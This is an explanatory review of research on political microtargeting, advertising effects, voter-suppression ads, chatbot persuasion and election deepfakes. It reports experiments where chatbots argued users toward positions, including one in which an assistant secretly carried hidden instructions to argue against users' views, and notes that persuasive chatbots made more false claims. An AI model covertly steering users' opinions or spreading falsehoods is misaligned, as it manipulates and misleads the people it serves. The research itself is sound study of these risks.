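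A bigger problem is that these studies measured how people rated advertisements, with items such as "Overall, I like this ad", and not whether they changed their vote. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis in which self-reported persuasion correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. Critics reply that a correlation between individuals does not show that the messages people rate as more persuasive actually persuade more. Carrella and colleagues describe this dispute and cite a trial that supports using ratings, in which vaping-prevention advertisements that people rated highly lowered their susceptibility to vaping much later. Ratings therefore probably carry some information about persuasion, but they can't support a count of voters. The simulation shows at most that 2,490 more people would rate the advertisement above the midpoint.

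### Do warnings help?

Carrella and colleagues ran three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 people, to test whether people would resist a targeted advertisement if they were told about the targeting. Each person rated five political advertisements that did not match their level of openness and ten that did, five of which came with a pop-up warning. The final version of the warning said that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you", probably as a result of psychological microtargeting.

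In all three studies, targeted advertisements without a warning scored 0.15 to 0.21 points higher than the others, so the advantage of matching appeared again. It was larger than in the 2024 work. One likely reason is that the researchers recruited only people from the top and bottom 30% for openness, where a match should matter most. Voters in the middle would probably show a smaller effect.

The pop-up warning lowered ratings by 0.03 points in each of the first two studies and by 0.06 in the third, and only the third result was statistically significant. Carrella and colleagues then ran an equivalence test and concluded that the effect was smaller than 0.126 points, too small to matter in practice.

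That limit was a default of one-tenth of a standard deviation, which is generous when the advantage to be removed is only about 0.17 points. In the third study, the pop-up's estimated effect was more than a third of the advantage, and the interval used for the test extended to about two-thirds. The warning clearly failed to cancel the effect of targeting, as the paper's title says, but we can't tell from the data whether it removed a useful part of that effect. The researchers suggest that some participants may even have taken the pop-up as a recommendation, since it described the advertisement as suited to them.

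## Does targeting voters with personal data change opinions or turnout?

Most microtargeting relies on party, age, race and voting record, which are easier to find out than personality and less prone to error. Whatever data a campaign uses, targeting can only improve on the effect an advertisement would have anyway. Many experiments have measured the effect of ordinary political advertising, and they have usually found it to be small.

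### What one advertisement does

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested real advertisements from the 2016 presidential race, the one Cambridge Analytica worked on. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned Americans to see either one or two current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked about the candidates. The 59 experiments covered 49 advertisements and 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

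The researchers also looked for groups that responded more strongly. Democrats, Republicans and independents moved by similar amounts, and so did people inside and outside the battleground states. If everyone responds alike, a campaign gains little by choosing who sees which advertisement. But the evidence that everyone responds alike is weaker than the article's title suggests. The article gave a P value of 0.96 for a test of whether effects on voting intention varied across advertisements and kinds of voter, which would mean no sign of variation. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the figure to 0.096, which is much closer to the usual threshold of 0.05. The same test for opinions of the candidates did detect variation. The researchers also did not measure personality, so they could not check whether it mattered.

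*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024) gives a better idea of how much advertisements differ, because it uses a much larger archive. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues obtained every test of a candidate's video advertisement that the company Swayable had run for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 elections. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable. Still, having every test is valuable, because campaigns that choose which tests to release may hide their failures.

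| Election | Advertisements | People | Average effect on voting intention | 95% interval | Standard deviation between advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 137 | 93,969 | 2.3 points | 1.6 to 2.9 | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 189 | 101,782 | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 292 | 302,589 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.3 |

People answered right after watching the ads, so the effects on election day would be much smaller. Advertising seems to have larger effects in less prominent races, probably because voters know less about the candidates.

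Hewitt and colleagues also had assistants label each advertisement for features that academics and consultants believe to be persuasive, such as anger, testimonials or new facts. A feature predicted success consistently across different kinds of election in only one of 39 comparisons. This result undercuts anyone selling a formula for persuasion, as Alexander Nix did. A campaign apparently has to test its advertisements to learn which ones work, which favors companies that sell such tests.

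### What a whole campaign does

Voters in contested states see many advertisements. Enos and Fowler (2015) wrote that few experiments had contacted a voter more than once, so researchers had "virtually no way of knowing" what a full campaign does. A pollster compared such experiments to judging the health effects of potato chips by feeding people a single chip.

In 2020 the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It used ordinary microtargeting, with scores for how likely each voter was to support Trump and how likely they were to vote, and targeted people in the middle who seemed to know little about politics. It withheld its advertisements from a randomly chosen control group. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (2023), by Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues,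 compared the turnout records of 1,711,547 targeted people with those of 287,735 people in the control group. Targeted people whom Facebook could identify were shown Acronym's advertisements an average of 754 times each.

Turnout was 0.06 points lower in the targeted group, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Because the data exclude average effects larger than about a third of a point, this is evidence that targeting had no meaningful average effect, not merely a failure to find one.

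Within that average, turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant, but the fall among Trump leaners alone was not. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the early-voting data, because they lacked party registration for most of the sample, so it deserves slightly less weight than a test planned from the start. Facebook matched only 60% of the targeted group to accounts, so the effect on people who actually saw the advertisements may have been up to two-thirds larger. Acronym had also lost some of its records, so the researchers had to exclude everyone over 55.

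About 3.3 million voters met Acronym's criteria, with roughly a quarter leaning towards Biden and another quarter towards Trump. If those who voted chose the candidate they leaned towards, then by a rough calculation the programme increased Biden's vote by about 3,500 and reduced Trump's by about 2,600 across five states. That works out at nearly $1,500 for each vote added to Biden's margin.

That leaves out anyone who changed sides, because turnout records show who voted but not for whom. A Phys.org news article, *Study of massive 2020 digital ad campaign to impact US presidential race* (2023), nonetheless reported that 0.4% more people had voted for Biden and 0.3% fewer for Trump. The closest evidence on changing sides is a smaller experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), who assigned digital advertisements at random and measured the Democratic share of the vote in each precinct.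 The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times and had only a small effect, which the researchers estimated fairly precisely.

### What targeting adds

Showing each person the right advertisement might still work better than showing everyone the same one. Ben Tappin and four colleagues measured the difference in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). The university's own account, MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, describes how they went about it in 2022:

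1. More than 23,000 people took part in a first round about one of two policies, an immigration bill or a universal basic income. Some got only basic information about the policy, and the rest watched one of many video advertisements about it. Chance decided which.
2. The researchers trained a model on the answers to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person.
3. More than 5,000 new people then got the basic information, the best single advertisement from the first round, one picked at random, or the one the model chose for them. The model used between one and four of each person's characteristics, such as party, age, ideology or moral values.

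Choosing each person's advertisement by one characteristic was about 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single advertisement. This is a fairer test than comparing matched advertisements with mismatched ones, as in the Facebook beauty campaign. But the 70% is relative, so it could mean a rise from 2 people in 100 to 3.4, or from 2 in 1,000 to 3.4. The study also measured support for a policy, which may be easier to change than a vote for president.

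Targeting by more characteristics added no further benefit. One likely reason is that each extra characteristic divides the sample into smaller groups, leaving fewer answers from which to estimate what suits each group. A campaign with more data might do better, but David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that such data are hard to get because campaigns seldom find out how anyone voted. The benefit of targeting also differed considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. Rand concluded that targeting is often worthwhile but "clearly not mind control". *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that messages the language model GPT-4 wrote for particular readers did no better than its best general message.

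A voter's party is on the public record in many American states. If a single fact like that provides all the gain from targeting, the thousands of further data points per person in Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch would have helped little in choosing advertisements, even if they were accurate.

One experiment did find an effect, but only among some voters. For *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa showed 1,416 people one of five real anti-Biden advertisements at random on 28 October 2020. He trained a model on their reactions, then used it to pick the most damaging advertisement for each of 845 others. Targeting made no difference on average. But among people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, the share intending to vote for Biden was 7.1 percentage points lower in the targeted group, and the share who disliked him was 8.7 points higher. Jacobs-Harukawa argued that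 an effect of this size could have reversed the result in Arizona, which Biden won by 0.3 points.

The true effect is probably much smaller. Only 586 people were in that group, so a difference had to reach roughly five to seven points to be statistically significant, and any smaller true effect would have been either missed or exaggerated. The result for voting intention also lost its significance under a different standard analysis. Jacobs-Harukawa filled his control group first and his targeted group second instead of assigning people at random, although he checked that the two groups looked alike. In the Swayable tests, a presidential advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.8 points compared with no political advertisement, so it would be surprising if picking a better one out of five moved them by seven.

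### Advertisements that tell people to stay at home

Everything so far concerns advertisements meant to win support. Advertisements meant to stop people from voting are much harder to study, because no ethical researcher would give randomly chosen voters the wrong polling day. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, posing as an African American group, ran a Facebook advertisement that told readers not to vote, and aimed it at people whose listed interests included Martin Luther King and Malcolm X.

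*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, January 2026) provides the best evidence that such efforts worked. About 13,500 members of a survey panel, who closely resembled the American voting-age population, installed a tool that recorded the online ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers searched the Facebook ads for four kinds of message: calls to boycott the election, false information about voting, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate from the viewer's own side. They counted 59,771 such ads, all from sponsors who had filed no campaign reports. The survey company and a data firm then matched the participants to official turnout records.

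Kim and colleagues recorded exposure directly and used official records of who voted, which gives their method advantages over earlier studies of Russian accounts on Twitter. Those studies found little sign that the accounts changed anyone's views, but the researchers had to infer who had seen the posts and relied on what people said about their opinions and votes.

Non-white voters in mostly minority counties of battleground states saw the most suppression advertisements, even after adjustment for income, education and party. To estimate the effect on turnout, the researchers gave different weights to the people who had seen none, so that as a group they matched the exposed people on 35 characteristics, including race, party, candidate preference and voting history. Turnout was 65.89% among those who had seen a suppression advertisement and 67.75% among those who had not. The difference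 of 1.86 points has an interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.2. Among smaller groups the estimates were far larger:

| Group | Turnout of exposed people compared with similar unexposed people |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −1.86 points |
| Voters in battleground states | −5.8 |
| Non-white voters in battleground states | −7.5 |
| Non-white voters in mostly minority counties | −15 |
| Non-white voters in mostly minority counties of battleground states | −17.3 |

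If these figures are right, a few weeks of anonymous advertising kept a large share of the targeted voters from voting in the states that decided the election. Kim and colleagues fairly object to experiments that report only average effects, because a national average would have hidden most of this one.

The main difficulty is that nobody assigned the advertisements at random. Kim and colleagues reply that people see an advertisement because someone targets them, not because they choose to. But targeting also selects certain kinds of people. A sponsor who wants to keep Democrats at home will look for those who already dislike Hillary Clinton, and Facebook's software will show the advertisement to those likely to respond. These people might well have stayed at home without seeing it. Adjusting for party, candidate preference and past voting corrects for some of this, but a survey question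 about candidates is a crude measure of disillusionment. In the comparison of advertising measurements described earlier, statistical adjustment often missed the true effect of Facebook advertising by a factor of three.

The researchers tested for hidden differences and report that their result held up in a check against turnout in 2012, when these advertisements could have had no effect. They also report that an unmeasured factor was unlikely to explain the result. The 2012 check makes it less likely that the exposed people were habitual non-voters, but it cannot rule out that they had lost interest in this election.

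The choice of comparison group also matters. Some of the unexposed people had seen other political advertisements and some had seen none. Exposed people voted less than those who had seen other political advertisements, but not significantly so, and their turnout did not differ significantly from that of people who had seen none. Each of these comparisons includes fewer people, so they do not refute the main result. But people who saw no political advertising are the natural baseline for testing whether an advertisement put anyone off voting. Ordinary political advertisements were associated with higher turnout in the same data, so part of the 1.86 points may reflect unusually high turnout among people who saw them rather than low turnout among people who saw the suppression advertisements.

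The largest estimates are also the least believable. A 17.3-point drop in turnout from online advertisements alone would exceed the entire turnout gap between white and non-white Americans in 2016, which was about 12 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of these estimates are imprecise. The study also defines suppression broadly, including the promotion of third-party candidates, which is a normal part of politics and may even lead some people to vote. The study is good evidence of who received these advertisements, but its evidence of their effects justifies concern and further research rather than a firm number.

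### Where the 4.7 million votes came from

Kim and colleagues wrote that the drop of 1.86 points "amounts to approximately 4.7 million fewer votes nationally". Dividing 4.7 million by 0.0186 gives about 253 million, roughly the number of adults in the United States at the time. The calculation therefore assumes that every adult saw a suppression advertisement. But 1.86 points is the estimated drop among people who did see one, compared with people who did not.

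The correct total depends on the share of adults who were exposed, which Kim and colleagues do not give in the main text of their article. If 10% were exposed, the same method gives about 470,000 missing votes, and if 30% were, about 1.4 million. Both totals still depend on the assumption that the advertisements caused the whole difference.

They compared their 4.7 million with Clinton's 2% lead, which they called "equivalent to 4.9 million votes". That figure contains a similar mistake, because her lead was about 2% of the people who voted, or 2.9 million. The comparison would mean little even with the right figures, because she won the popular vote but lost the election in a few states, and because nobody knows how the missing voters would have voted. The researchers overstated the 4.7 million but were careful elsewhere in the article, where they called the average effect small and warned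 that observational data can't show what caused it.

Three years earlier, Aggarwal and colleagues had argued that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertising could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election, because Acronym had spent about sixty times as much and achieved little. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kim and colleagues counted advertisements from every undisclosed sponsor, not just Russia, and Acronym did not tell people to boycott an election.

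### When a small effect decides an election

Persuading a voter to switch sides is worth more to a campaign than changing whether someone votes, because it moves the margin by two votes instead of one. Advertisements change some voters' minds, mostly in races where the candidates are little known.

Online advertisements have done little to get supporters to the polls. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports that earlier studies of turnout sometimes found small gains, or gains only under certain conditions, but more often found no effect. The paper also found no effect from advertisements urging people to register, though registering online often takes less than five minutes.

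Discouraging people from voting could be easier than persuading or mobilising them. Someone who believes a false polling date misses the vote without changing their mind about anything. Targeting may also suit negative messages best. In the theoretical model in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025), a politician usually does best by targeting groups who favour the opponent. *Nano targeting or mass appeal* (LSE Impact Blog, 2025) argues that opponents of climate policy can reduce support by showing each person only the measures that person dislikes, whereas broad appeals are enough to raise support. Neither source measured turnout, so how much targeting discourages voting is much less certain than how much it persuades or mobilises.

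Suppose five million people vote in a state and the candidates finish 15,000 votes apart, a margin of 0.3 points. A campaign that reached a million people could close the gap by converting 7,500 of its opponent's voters, or 0.75% of those it reached. That is about the effect a presidential advertisement has when people are surveyed minutes after watching it, before they forget it. Alternatively, the campaign could turn out 15,000 more of its own supporters, or 1.5% of the people it reached, which is several times the effect Acronym had on turnout among Biden leaners.

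A rich campaign could win 15,000 votes without any personal data. Hewitt and colleagues use an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 per vote gained, so 15,000 votes would cost $3 million. In their simulations, a campaign with $5 million gained about 15,000 more votes by testing its advertisements first and running the best one. This result assumes that differences between advertisements in a survey carry over proportionally to real elections, which nobody has tested. Opponents can also spend money and test their advertisements.

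Trump won Michigan by less than 0.3 percentage points in 2016. Targeted advertising could have decided a race that close, but so could a late news story or one more rally. Crediting the targeting would require an estimate of how many more votes it moved than the campaign's best untargeted advertisement would have moved among the same people. Nobody has published that estimate for Cambridge Analytica.

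## Have AI chatbots made the fear of personalised persuasion come true?

Chatbots have proved persuasive in experiments, but using personal facts about people adds little to the effect. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 revived the fear that Cambridge Analytica had aroused, because language models, the systems behind such chatbots, can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost and can reply when the voter disagrees. A campaign that pays people to write its advertisements can afford far fewer versions, and the beauty retailer's Facebook campaign had ten.

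*Artificial Influence* (2023), an early statement of the fear, claimed, "Persuasion is most effective when it is personal." In support, it cited a figure that 76% of customers are frustrated by impersonal recommendations, which is evidence of what shoppers like, not of what changes their minds. Better evidence was scarce. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) reported that language models could infer someone's politics from a single tweet, but none of the three experiments they found on targeting and attitudes showed a significant difference between targeted and untargeted messages. They also repeated the claim that Cambridge Analytica had targeted advertisements in the Brexit referendum, years after the Information Commissioner had found no evidence for it.

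### Tailored messages against general ones

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts ran the first large test, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Participants gave facts about themselves, such as their age, education and party. GPT-4 then wrote some of them a 200-word message on one of four political issues, using one to nine of those facts. Others read GPT-4's best general message, or one tailored to incorrect facts about them. Compared with a control group, the general message moved opinion by 6.2 percentage points, the correctly tailored one by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.1. Using nine facts worked no better than using one.

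The gap between the general and the correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that tailoring makes messages less persuasive. But the tailored messages did significantly worse on two of the four issues. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes about groups of voters.

On support for NATO, correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 5.6 points, wrongly tailored ones by 1.0, and the general message by 8.4. Without the general message for comparison, the test could have given the impression that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Experiments on donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* had a similar result. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than general ones, but correctly tailored appeals beat general ones in only one of two studies. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in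 *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that general messages can also be persuasive on divisive subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) added conversation to the comparison in two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 either wrote a general message, wrote a tailored one, argued with the participant for six turns, or asked questions meant to make the participant reconsider. Most of these approaches moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the general message. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about two points, so they are evidence against a large benefit from tailoring but could have missed a small one.

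### Facts rather than profiles

The largest study measured how much each factor thought to make chatbots persuasive changes people's views. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

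| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Using personal data about the participant | 0.43 points |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 with GPT-4o, 3.60 with GPT-4.5 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

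The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size. They differed in post-training, the training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

The researchers tried personalisation in three ways. They told the model each person's opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other facts about the person, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. No method added more than one point. The average gain was 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), compared with an average effect of 9.4 points for a conversation. The gain is probably real, but Argyle and colleagues could not have detected one so small.

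Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, or roughly 10 points instead of 7. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, perhaps because their conversations lasted a few minutes at most, compared with an average of nine minutes here. Some of the advantage may come from tailoring, because a chatbot that answers an objection is adapting to the person who raised it, even if it knows nothing else about them. Some may also come from length, since a conversation can run to far more than 200 words.

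Several results suggest that the amount of information the models gave made them persuasive. Of the eight strategies the researchers gave the models, supplying facts and evidence worked best, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument to suit the listener's values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

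*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested the effect of quantity directly. It compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had spent about eight hours researching the issues. The chatbots moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The chatbots' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. In a second study, the researchers held some chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed. These chatbots made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and were no more persuasive than debaters who had returned after extra coaching.

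When the chatbots made more claims, they also made more false ones. Fact-checking in the 2025 study rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the figure for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information. When they told another model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason the chatbots persuaded people.

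### A debate in which personal data helped

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, did find a benefit from personal data. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4, and assigned sides at random. Some opponents also received six facts about the participant, including age, education and politics. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement with its side than a human opponent without them (confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents gained no detectable benefit from the same facts.

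The 81% rise in odds corresponds, by a simpler analysis, to only 0.36 points on a five-point scale. The comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data rests on 150 debates of each kind and only just reached statistical significance. Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present many facts, and choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one. For chatbots that write at length, the study with 76,977 people gives the better estimate.

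### Chatbots in real elections

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before elections in three countries. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Every chatbot tailored its arguments to the participant's stated preferences, so this result can't show whether tailoring helped.

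The chatbots had the most effect on people who opposed the candidate being promoted. One of the researchers told Science in Poland that, in chats about policy, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. Science in Poland put these effects at about four times those of traditional advertising. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gave 1.5 points for the pro-Trump chatbot, possibly because that figure included chats about the candidates' personalities. In Canada and Poland, many of the shifts reached about 10 points.

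Like the ratings in the personality studies, these results show movement along a scale, not how many votes changed. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) pointed out, and had agreed to talk to it.

### Voters who are free to leave

Experiments with paid participants cannot show how many voters would start or continue a political conversation with a chatbot. The British participants in 2025 could leave after two turns but continued for seven on average, which suggests that they found the chats engaging. However, they had already agreed to take a survey, whereas a voter who gets a message from a campaign's chatbot can simply delete it.

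Suppose a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, but only 2 in 100 of the voters it contacts talk to it. The average shift among everyone contacted is then 0.2 points. If a third of that shift lasts until polling day, about 0.07 points remain.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions much closer to everyday use. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

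The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by an estimated 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, and by an estimated 21 points after the conversation.

Most participants rarely discussed anything that let the assistant bring up a basic income. After five weeks, only a third had seen it mentioned. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page, 40% never saw a mention. Rare exposure explains only part of the weak result, because even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was just 0.068 standard deviations. A few sentences in a chat about something else are probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation. Participants also found the secretly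 instructed assistant more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

Real effects could be smaller than in the study by Velez and colleagues, because they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move. Real effects could also be larger, because their instructions were deliberately restrained. The study tested hidden persuasion by an assistant, so it is less informative about campaigns that use AI to text voters openly.

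An assistant that isn't told to persuade may have no effect on people's opinions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that models told to argue one side moved opinion by more than 10 points compared with the same models talking normally. The normal conversations had no detectable effect, and the data ruled out any effect large enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance for one that would matter.

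The effect also weakens over time. The researchers who had tested the debaters surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Opinions may also be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying facts about the issue, which had been among the best ways to change opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The increase in signatures was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This suggests that studies of opinion could miss a chatbot's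 ability to mobilise supporters, although signing a petition takes little effort and the researchers had again paid people to talk to the chatbot.

### The wrong mechanism

The warnings claimed that machines would change people's minds and that they would do it by exploiting personal data. Experiments support the first claim when people agree to a conversation, but give the second little support. A warning can therefore be wrong about the mechanism and still partly right about the danger. Anyone who cites the poor results of tailoring as proof that AI persuasion is hype understates that danger.

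Which precautions would help depends on how chatbots persuade people. Limits on personal data may be worth having for privacy, but on the 2025 estimates they would reduce the average persuasive effect, about nine points, by less than half a point. Checking chatbots' claims would address more of the problem, because their audiences are bad at doing so themselves. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants thought that partner had lied.

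Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could put the same questions to a chatbot over time and check whether its slant changes, because even hidden persuasion has to appear in the replies. But auditing the large companies would not cover everyone who can build a persuasive chatbot. In the 2025 study, a small, freely available model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once the researchers added a second model to choose its most persuasive replies.

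## Did deepfakes and recommendation algorithms do the damage predicted?

Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings of things that never happened, did not upend the 2024 elections, although many officials and commentators had feared they would. American campaigns used AI-made footage far more in 2026 than in 2024. There is little evidence that recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube and Facebook, turn many ordinary users into extremists. But two recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, show that changing users' feeds can change their political attitudes.

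### The forecasts for 2024

Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the world's most severe short-term risk and wrote that "AI is amplifying manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies". In the months after ChatGPT's release, other commentators expected a "disinformation nightmare", according to Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*.

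Some experts were more careful. In August 2024, the computer scientist Hany Farid said in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac) that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely impact" the election but that nobody knew by how much. That was a fair statement of the evidence, but it specified no minimum effect, so even one deceived voter would have made the prediction true.

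Confirming the stronger forecasts would have required deepfakes to reach a large share of voters, deceive them, and change enough votes to matter in a close race. At a minimum, AI should have produced many of the falsehoods that spread most widely.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had doubted these predictions in October 2023. In *Misinformation reloaded?* they argued that the supply of false stories already far exceeded demand, so producing more would make little difference. They expected more realistic fakes to add little, because crude ones already satisfied the people who wanted to believe them. They also doubted that personalised falsehoods would persuade many people, since political messages in general persuade few.

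### What observers found in 2024

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, monitored that year's elections. It counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections, and found no significant evidence that AI had changed a result. Its researchers reached a similar conclusion after the American election, but they also thought AI content had amplified other disinformation and inflamed political arguments.

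*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviews every case WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. In 39 of the 78, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using a voice actor, a video editor or someone skilled in Photoshop. Reason noted that one video in the collection didn't involve AI at all, because its makers had hired an actor.

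Those estimates are about marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. The saving on a single fake is trivial to any serious campaign. It matters more to someone who wants a thousand different fakes and might pay $300,000 without AI and very little with it. Kapoor and Narayanan's review covers only cases that journalists had noticed, so it can't show how many people saw each fake or how many fakes journalists missed.

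However, other evidence supports the same conclusion. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found that "cheap fakes", such as real photographs with false captions, were about seven times as common as AI-made content among the viral election falsehoods it collected. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, said in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* that AI had not driven two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks: that immigrants were eating pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief.

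In January 2024, as many as 20,000 New Hampshire voters received the year's most notorious deepfake, a phone call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden told them to save their votes for November instead of voting in the primary. According to PolitiFact, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) calls the impact of such fakes limited. That judgment is reasonable, since Biden won the primary easily, but it is not a measurement of how many people stayed home.

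In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the outsized effects predicted for 2024 "did not happen" and that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI. This seems right for the year as a whole. If AI made only a small part of the false content, it can't have done most of whatever damage false content did. The evidence is weaker for small local races, because national media mostly covered deepfakes of national politicians. That is one reason researchers at New York University began an archive of AI campaign material, as they explain in Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*. Fakes, like ordinary advertisements, may work best when voters know little about the candidates.

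### Why so little happened

Kapoor and Narayanan think demand is the main limit on misinformation, because people share falsehoods that suit their side even when they don't look convincing. Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, adding that people share political stories partly to show which side they are on.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the people who make political content held back. It found that influencers and political consultants mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side, because a hidden attack could bring lawsuits and embarrassment. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If demand is the limit, deepfakes should continue to have little effect however good they become, but fear of embarrassment can fade quickly once a few campaigns have used deepfakes and got away with it.

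Precautions may have helped too. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election. But anyone could get such images from less strict tools, including Grok, the chatbot on X, so the refusals probably explain only a small part of the result.

### The midterms of November 2026

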